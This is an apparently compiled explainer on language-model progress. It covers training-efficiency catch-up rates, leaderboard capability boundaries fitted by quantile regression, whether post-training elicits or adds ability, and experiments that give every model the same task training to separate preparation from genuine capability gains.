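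Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first. Later developers know that the capability is possible, may have read how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon models trained with less compute will gain a capability, but frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from. An analyst who used the catch-up rate to judge a new frontier model would expect too high a score and could mistake a real advance for ordinary progress.

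The catch-up estimate is also very noisy. The rate was 8.6 times a year at an index score of 20, but nearly 30,000 times a year at a score of 45, where the data cover only seven months. The 57-fold result, which Scher rounds to 60, comes from a weighted average of the logarithms of these rates. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers it to about 25. The median of 16 depends less on extreme rates. Ho and colleagues used a similar method on their own data and got rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

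Commenters on Scher's full post also pointed out that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks or have seen more of their questions, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to answering, which the estimate does not count. Scher agreed that missing closed models could matter. OpenAI's o1 reached roughly the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and plausibly with less compute, but he had no good estimate for it. Starting from Grok 3 rather than o1 makes the later fall in compute look steeper. One commenter suspected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but removing both lowered the weighted average only to 44 and left the median unchanged. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

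Comparing just two models can give absurd estimates of how quickly training efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a 244-million-fold (5¹²) efficiency gain per year. More likely, the two developers were not equally efficient to begin with.

Some other estimates are close to the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times by Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of open models and allowed for cheaper hardware. These estimates measure very different things, so their agreement is only modest support for a rate near 3. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to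 50.

### Better data and the effect of scale

A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain over six years. Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design and training algorithms could account for a gain that large between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. It thinks much of the gain came from data, as developers moved from poorly filtered web text to carefully processed and often synthetic material aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do. If so, the kind of data that set Phi apart in 2023 has since become common. But data may not explain all of the gain, because some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and those trained on a lot of synthetic text.

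Another possibility is that some improvements help more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A developer who trained a larger Transformer would therefore move further above the LSTM trend without inventing anything new.

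Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that new methods raise the trend line by the same amount at every scale. If new methods also make the line steeper, the largest models will be furthest above the old trend, and their residuals will combine the effects of better methods and greater scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had too little data to test it.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the claim that the gain exceeds 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOPs extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Efficiency gains that grow with scale also do little to explain the most recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and it considers better data the more likely cause.

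## What post-training achieves at a fixed compute budget

Models built on the same base model can get very different scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that ran until March 2025, listed more than 600 models built on Llama 3 8B. They share the same pre-training compute, so they form a vertical column on a chart of score against pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues estimated how high these columns reach at each level of compute, and examined whether the height changes as post-training methods develop.

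The dataset covers about 5,000 models from the leaderboard and about 2,400 others that the researchers evaluated themselves, mostly released between April 2024 and March 2026. The six benchmarks are IFEval (following explicit instructions), MuSR (multi-step reasoning), BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of MATH.

### A curve through the top 2%

Zhang and colleagues want to tell developers what a given compute budget can reliably achieve, so they estimate the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores at each level of pre-training compute. They call this the capability boundary. They don't use the average because it would mix good post-training with failed experiments, or the maximum because it depends on how many people tried.

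Ordinary regression squares the errors and treats a model 10 points above the curve the same as one 10 points below it. Quantile regression uses an unequal penalty, the pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the boundary, the loss is

0.98 × r for a model above the boundary,

0.02 × |r| for a model below it.

A model above the boundary adds 49 times as much loss as one equally far below. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are above the boundary. Raising it slightly reduces the loss from those five by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 units and increases the loss from the other 95 by 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the boundary moves up. With two models above, the decrease and increase are both 1.96, and the boundary stays where it is. Zhang and colleagues smooth the corner where the two penalties meet, which makes the fit easier to compute and barely changes the result.

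The boundary itself is an S-shaped curve,

q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability indexes. The floor, y₀, is the score that the curve approaches at very low compute. L is the total rise, so y₀ + L is the ceiling. β determines how steeply the curve climbs, and its midpoint is at z = −a/β. With an invented floor of 5%, a rise of 85 points, β = 2 and a midpoint of 10²⁴ FLOPs, the boundary is 47.5% at the midpoint and about 80% with ten times the compute. Further compute could add only another 10 points.

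### How old boundaries fared on new models

To test whether the boundaries held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into one period up to June 2024 and three quarterly periods from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked it against models from the next, within the range of compute that both periods covered.

If a boundary still holds, 98% of the new models should be at or below it. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A more flexible rising curve was off by an average of 2.4 points, so the extra flexibility did not help.

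These percentages refer to the share of models below the boundary, not to errors in predicted scores. A small error doesn't show that a boundary is useful. A boundary at 100% accuracy would be off by only 2 points, because all the models would be below it instead of 98%. The pinball loss also penalizes the distance between the boundary and the scores below it, so if scores averaged 40%, that boundary would have a loss of about 0.012. On new models, the sigmoid's loss was 0.0049, compared with 0.0062 for the flat line, which ignores compute. Compute therefore helps predict the boundary, reducing the loss by about a fifth.

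The results differ between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Did the old boundary hold for new models? | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | Too many models above it, mainly at first | Large |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% | Yes, within 2 points | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | Yes, within 2 points | Small |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | Too many models above it, mainly at first | Large |
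| MuSR | 54% | Yes, within 2 points | Small |
| GPQA | 42% | Yes, within 2 points | Small |

Being within 2 percentage points of the intended 2% means that up to 4% of new models could exceed the old boundary. Even so, four boundaries changed little while developers released many new models and post-training recipes.

Mathematics changed the most. Zhang and colleagues describe its boundary as consistently advancing, but it rose unevenly, with the clearest excess of high scores between the first two periods. When they repeated the analysis using parameter count instead of compute, the curves for mathematics and instruction following rose at first and then settled. Among the models they evaluated themselves, the mathematics boundary rose again, mainly at high compute, with little sign of general improvement at lower compute.

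### Why mathematics and knowledge differ

Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of official base models. Base models are already close to the boundary for their compute on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, where post-training raises their scores much more. MATH and IFEval are also the two benchmarks whose boundaries moved. A pair picked at random from the six benchmarks would be these two one time in 15, so the overlap modestly supports the idea that better post-training moved the boundaries.

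A plausible explanation is that a model cannot work out a fact it never learned, but can often solve a mathematics problem by taking more care over the steps. The difference between reasoning and knowledge does not fully explain the results, however, because post-training also added little on BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which both test reasoning. Mathematics and instruction following both produce results that a computer can easily check during training.

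The late-period boundaries for 13-billion-parameter models, 94% on the hardest MATH problems and 52% on MMLU-Pro, show the same contrast, but they come from a separate fit to parameter count and release date. Models of the same size can take very different amounts of compute to train. Llama 2 13B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen models have been trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on that many would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 18 times as much as Llama 2 13B. Longer pre-training may therefore account for part of the rise in mathematics scores at this size.

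Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, while small ones have nearly caught up in mathematics. Their late-period fit supports this in percentage points, since doubling the parameter count from 13 billion would raise the boundary by about 8 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 on MATH. In logits, however, the gain is larger on MATH (0.53 against 0.33). Small models may appear to have caught up on MATH partly because scores there are close to the maximum.

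Compute can also stop predicting mathematics scores altogether. Zhang and colleagues studied frontier models, many of them closed, and found that GPQA scores rose with training compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and on a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, did not. A frontier model's compute residual in mathematics may therefore add little information beyond its raw score.

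### One model above the boundary, or many

By design, 2% of models exceed the boundary in the period used to fit it. If nothing changes and 100 new models come out, there is an 87% chance that at least one exceeds it, so a single model above the boundary is weak evidence of a change. The chance that eight or more of the 100 exceed it is only about 1 in 1,000. If that happens on mathematics but not on MMLU-Pro, many developers have probably made a similar change to their recipes that helps with mathematics in particular.

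The 1 in 1,000 figure holds only if the models are independent, so its reliability depends on how many base models and developers the group includes. The fit controls only for the amount of pre-training compute, so the "recipe" that puts models above the boundary may include better pre-training data, better post-training, or both.

### Other explanations for the rise in mathematics

Task-targeted pre-training could raise the boundary even if nobody improved their post-training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. They wrote the same kinds of problem in different settings, such as a zoo or a school, varied how often one setting appeared in pre-training, and then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning. When the setting made up 0.1%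 or less of the pre-training data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even the longest problems in that setting, although pre-training had included only the simplest ones.

In the same study, some models went through mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning that used data closer to the final task. On the hardest problems, they did 10.8% better than models that spent the same compute on reinforcement learning alone. Small changes in earlier training data can therefore make later training much more effective, and on a leaderboard the improvement would look like better post-training. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and the problems were far more uniform than real mathematics questions.

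Researchers can separate the effects of pre-training and post-training by looking at new models built on old base models. Pre-training was already finished for these models, so any rise in their scores must come from later training, which could still include leaked test questions or answers copied from stronger models. Giving all the models the same task training can also remove differences in preparation.

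The mix of models on the leaderboard also changed. Among base models with at least ten derivatives in a period, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for about 8% of entries up to June 2024 and 60% in early 2025. Qwen models are known for being strong at mathematics, so this shift could raise the boundary even if post-training did not improve.

The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, because the clearest excess of high mathematics scores came in the second period, when the Qwen share had reached only about 11%. But a small group of models can greatly change the share above a 98th-percentile boundary. That period included 14 models built on the new Qwen2.5-7B, about 4% of the entries counted. If all 14 exceeded the old boundary, that alone would raise the share above it to three times the expected level.

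The leaderboard data could support a more direct test using only derivatives of Llama 3 8B, which number between 113 and 197 in each of the four periods. If the best of these improved at mathematics from one period to the next, neither a new base model nor a change in the mix of base models could explain it. The top 2% would be only two to four models per period, so the top 10% would give a steadier comparison.

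Leakage is harder to dismiss, because the widely used Qwen models seem to have memorised part of MATH. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a 500-question subset of the benchmark, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B for 21.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a newer test from May 2025, none of the three completed any question exactly.

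Memorisation can also make post-training look effective when it teaches the model nothing. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. They then tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on these problems, while correct rewards raised performance beyond the base model's limit. Leakage can therefore explain some gains on MATH, but not all the benefits of post-training. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of leakage on AIME 2025, although their check could not detect inflated MATH scores.

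The prompt format also complicates comparisons between base and post-trained models. Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template, a fixed layout for questions and replies, than without it. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Some of the gap between base models and the boundary may also come from the prompt format.

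### Drawing out ability or adding it

If post-training can raise a score this much, it may be giving the model a new ability or making an existing one easier to use. Researchers often test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail it on a leaderboard that allows one attempt, but it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Raising its single-attempt success rate from 2% to 80% greatly improves its score, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

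Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were merely guessing, the researchers read the models' solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems they had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. The researchers conclude that this training makes good solutions more frequent but reduces the range of problems the model can solve. Distillation from a stronger model, by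 contrast, could introduce new ways of reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated which token choices account for such gains. Reinforcement learning had raised the one-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

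The experiment suggests that the base model could already carry out most steps of a correct solution. But each token the trained model inserted also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the solutions became almost twice as long. The trained model also had to run at every step to supply these tokens, so the experiment does not show that the base model could have found the right ones itself.

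Making existing skills more reliable may also be enough to create a new ability, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the success rate on a five-step problem becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. To test this idea, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Single-step success predicted whole-problem success well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some unsolvable problems became solvable, while performance on others got worse.

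Much of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is about definitions. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%, because 128 attempts could all fail at that rate. But a model with a 0.24% success rate still has a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. So whether an improvement counts as a new ability can depend on how many attempts the model is given.

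The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pre-trained their models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved one-attempt accuracy on problems in this range, but not the share solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised the share solved within 128 attempts by up to 42% on problems outside the original range. Training on much harder problems worked less well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that if every attempt fails, there is no success to reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning.

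Another approach is to measure how much a model has to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. With 10 to 100 parameters, they recovered up to 50% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and with thousands to tens of thousands they recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes. That seems too little to contain a new skill in mathematics, but it could be enough to change when the model uses a skill it already has. The 50% is the best case, so some tasks may need much larger changes.

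Scores before training cannot show which of these will happen. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and one with no ability can start with the same score. They measure the information that training adds by

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss).

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.1. One reaches 0.1 after five examples, so its total loss above that final level is at most 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples and accumulates about 9,500 bits, so it had to learn about 1,000 times as much for the same improvement. *Bits That Count* reports that, in experiments on several model families, drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a similar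 level, and sometimes only a single example.

If a new post-training recipe mainly draws out existing ability, other teams should be able to apply it to older base models with few resources, and many models should soon exceed the old boundary. If it teaches something new, those teams will need more data and the gain should spread more slowly. A leaderboard can show how quickly a gain spreads, but calculating the information measure requires each model's losses during training.

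## Experiments that give every model the same task training

Training on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise a model's score even if the model never sees the benchmark's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in the pre-training of Qwen 1.5, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pre-training text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how mixtures affected benchmark scores.

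Training data chosen to match a benchmark can still resemble it fairly loosely. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pre-training data by scoring web documents on their resemblance to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so a search for copied test questions would probably find little.

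Outsiders can rarely tell how much task training a developer has done, because most recent models' pre-training data is secret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got around this by giving every model the same task training and checking which differences between them remained.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as pre-training on instruction data. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted

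A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pre-training compute, and r is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise above r once log C reaches c_e, and α is the slope from there on. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute, in effect a residual that the whole generation shares. ε is whatever remains.

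Suppose guessing gives 25%, scores start to rise at 10²² FLOPs, and each tenfold increase in compute after that adds 20 points. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs should then score 45%. If θ is 7.3 points, a newer model trained with the same compute should score 52.3%, and an older model would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match it.

The actual lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, using standard errors that account for similarity between models from the same family.

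The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, using one dataset for each kind of task. For multiple-choice questions, they used MMLU's auxiliary training set, which has about 100,000 examples (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, they combined two collections of worked problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens). They trained each model on each dataset for three passes. Even the mathematics training came to at most 0.2% of any model's pre-training compute.

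After this training, the gap on both benchmarks was 0.5 points and no longer significant. On MMLU, the older models were slightly ahead. Older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose more than ten points from chance level.

The fine-tuning also made scores easier to predict. The share of variance that the regression left unexplained fell from 5.7% to 1.1% on MMLU and from 9.9% to 4.2% on GSM8K. Much of the ordinary scatter around a compute trend may therefore come from differences in how well models are prepared for the test.

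Moving the November 2023 cutoff changes the results little. With a September 2023 cutoff, the gaps were 7.4 points on MMLU and 15.8 on GSM8K, and with January 2024 they were 5.6 and 14.6. Fine-tuning reduced all four to 1.4 points or less. Dividing the models by language instead of date gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning reduced both gaps to about one point. This makes it harder to attribute the newer models' original lead to something that improved steadily over time.

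### Recreating the gap on purpose

If task training caused the newer models' lead, giving it only to older models should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the older models as a control group and fine-tuned copies of those trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the compute used for the smallest newer model. The fine-tuned copies led the control group by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, which the researchers expected because every copy had task training, while some of the newer models may not have.

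They then fine-tuned both groups, including the copies that had already had task training. The gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from task training.

This experiment shows that task training is enough to create a gap of the right size. Newer models may still have gained their lead in another way, because better pre-training data could also have produced a lead of that size.

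### The same questions in another format

Another check changed the test instead of the models. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag have four possible answers per question. Their standard evaluation, called a cloze evaluation, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most likely one. The model never sees the list of options. In MMLU, the model normally sees the options and picks a letter.

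With cloze evaluation, newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the MMLU auxiliary set reduced these gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Testing MMLU with cloze evaluation instead of lettered options also cut the newer models' lead, from 6.8 points to 0.8.

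These results suggest that memorised questions are not the main cause. A model that had memorised the content of a question and its answer should do better in either format, but the newer models did better only when they had to choose a letter. The researchers conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

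The disappearance of the gap after fine-tuning also suggests that the newer models' lead did not come from leaked MMLU answers. Fine-tuning older models on other questions would not give them those answers, so a lead based on leaks should mostly have survived, unless the fine-tuning made newer models forget the answers.

The case against leakage is weaker for GSM8K, because its questions have no answer options to add or remove. The maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard also reported that some instruction datasets included GSM8K material. This material could be the official training questions, which would count as task training, or the test questions, which would be leakage.

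### Families, efficiency and emergence

The adjustment also changes comparisons between developers. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 did better than Llama 2 at similar compute, and every Pythia model scored at about chance level, so it wasn't clear that making Pythia larger helped. After fine-tuning, the three families followed very similar trends. Across all 56 models, the average model moved 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

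To measure progress, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew two frontiers through the best scores at each level of compute, one for the older models and one for all models. Fine-tuning shrank the area between the two frontiers to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Some of the algorithmic progress estimated from benchmark scores may therefore reflect task preparation rather than efficiency.

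The remaining efficiency gain may be larger than it looks. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of training compute and performed about equally well, but Llama 3 8B used about 1,900 training tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B about 29. Standard scaling laws imply that training a small model on so much text is an inefficient way to lower its loss, so Llama 3 8B should have done worse. Better data or methods may have made up the difference, in which case comparing the two scores understates the improvement. The smaller model also takes much less compute to run, which a chart of score against training compute doesn't show.

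Task training also makes apparent jumps with scale less abrupt. Among older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, their scores first rose above chance at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, 23 times less compute. A straight line also fit the scores better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. Smaller models had apparently learned some of the knowledge needed for MMLU but could not use the answer format.

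One common explanation for such jumps is that accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the correct answer. Performance on MMLU still rose sharply under the Brier score, so right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the jump.

### Where a gap remained

The researchers also tested the same fine-tuned models on five benchmarks from the leaderboard's second version. They had not chosen the training data with these benchmarks in mind.

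| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning (points) | Gap after (points) | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |

The leaderboard's maintainers thought leakage was unlikely for GPQA, because access to its questions is restricted, and for MuSR, because it was new. Newer models still scored higher on both, but their lead disappeared after fine-tuning. A benchmark can therefore favour models trained on similar tasks even if none of its questions have leaked.

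The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH might have remained because the training data was a poor match for these benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the gap after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. MATH uses far more mathematical typesetting than the training problems did, but the researchers did not run a similar check on MATH.

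The remaining 1.3-point gap on MATH is also less trivial than it looks, because base models scored very low on these problems. An increase from 5% to 6.3% is 0.24 logits, nearly as large as the 0.29 logits between 45% and 52.3%. Newer models may really have been better at hard mathematics, which would fit the later rise in the best post-trained models' scores.

Results were similar to those for the base models in another 36 models that had already been tuned for instructions or chat. Newer models initially scored 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but the same task training reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7 points. The researchers suggest that the initial gaps were so large because developers in early 2023 tuned chat models to please users and only later began to target benchmark scores too.

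### What the causal claim assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what has to be true for the experiment to identify task training as the cause. In a simplified form, their model is

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

where T is the unknown amount of task training, η is a constant, and δ and ε are noise. Being newer can raise accuracy through more task training, which contributes γφ, or in some other way, which contributes ψ. Fine-tuning sets T to the same value for every model. Any lead that newer models still have at equal compute is then an estimate of ψ, and the change in their lead is an estimate of γφ.

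The estimates of γφ were 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The estimates of ψ were −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). On GSM8K, a 95% interval for ψ runs from roughly −6 to +6 points. The data support task training as the main explanation, but something else could still account for nearly a third of the newer models' 19-point lead.

Giving every model the same extra task training sets T to the same value only if task training eventually stops helping. Otherwise, newer models would keep their head start. The researchers' evidence that it does stop helping is that the older models caught up. This is less circular than it sounds, because the older models would have stayed behind if the head start had survived.

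The model also assumes that fine-tuning after pre-training has the same effect as mixing task data into pre-training. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish newer models from older ones using only compute and benchmark score. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, where chance is 50%. After they fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, its accuracy fell to 52% and 53%. Fine-tuned older models thus get about the same scores for their compute as newer ones, although they could still differ in ways these benchmarks don't measure.

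### Whether fine-tuning erases real differences

Models with more compute still did better after fine-tuning, and the relationship between compute and performance became clearer. The training therefore did not make all models look alike, which would have made equal scores afterward mean little.

Fine-tuning could still have harmed the newer models more than the older ones. Several newer models, including Qwen 2, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, so the researchers used a lower rate for these. They also repeated the MMLU experiment with the best of five learning rates for each newer model, while keeping the original settings for the older ones. This moved the newer models from 0.5 points behind to 0.5 points ahead, but the difference was still not significant.

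A harder problem is that task training can teach real skills. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably makes a model better at school mathematics as well as at the format of GSM8K. If a newer model had already learned the mathematics during pre-training and an older one had not, the newer model was more capable before the experiment, and the older one caught up by learning the same mathematics.

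The results suggest that GSM8K required more learning than MMLU. Training on 64,000 multiple-choice examples cut the compute needed to rise above chance on MMLU by a factor of 23. On GSM8K, the same number of mathematics problems cut it by a factor of only 5, and 320,000 problems cut it by a factor of 17. The cloze results are good evidence that the newer models' advantage on MMLU was mostly skill with the format. The experiment also shows that a small amount of training can reproduce their advantage on GSM8K, but it doesn't show that this advantage was superficial.

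Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. Developers usually adapt base models before use, so the researchers consider it more useful to compare the models after equal preparation.

That is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a base model to adapt, but the unadjusted score is more relevant to what a released model can do today. A 19-point lead in mathematics is a real difference however the developer achieved it. The adjustment helps explain why the model is ahead. If the lead disappears after the adjustment, other developers could probably match it with modest extra training on older models.

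### Ranking models after equal training

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) call a model's score after task training its potential. They recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score, which better reflects how ready the model is for use.

They fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised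 the average τ only to 0.61.

The choice of benchmarks may have slightly strengthened the result. The researchers left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, and one whose original ranking of the models conflicted with nearly all the others.

The follow-up also found that a single dimension captured more of the variation in models' scores after fine-tuning. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86% across all models, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt suggest that the smaller components in ordinary scores partly reflect how much each model has practised particular tasks. If so, some apparent specialisation is uneven preparation that fine-tuning can remove. But the 24 benchmarks include no programming or long agent tasks, so the result doesn't show that differences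 in those skills would also disappear.

Fine-tuning could have created this agreement by favouring the same models on every benchmark. To check, the researchers ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted text published in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the agreement seems to reflect something already present in the models.

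Much of the agreement between benchmarks after fine-tuning reflects scale, since the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the average τ only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of model pairs in opposite orders. For models with 9 to 10 billion parameters, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Some disagreement is inevitable when models are nearly equal. But identifying an off-trend model means comparing it with others that used similar compute, and a ranking based on potential is least reliable for those comparisons.

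### Reasoning models and closed models

The original method needs suitable training data, and for reasoning tasks the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. So an adjusted gap of a few points between reasoning models could easily be due to the choice of training data.

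Wang and Heckel use reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself instead. They first train the model on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. The model then answers each of the other questions 32 times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. This uses the test questions but not their correct answers. Changing the one labelled question altered the MATH-500 score by less than a point. Models trained on half of MATH-500 did almost as well on the other half.

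They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models that other teams had built on it with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. In published scores, these models led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same extra training, that lead almost disappeared. The gaps were also small for 1.5-billion-parameter versions and on harder competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that distillation from a stronger reasoning model had added something the extra training could not.

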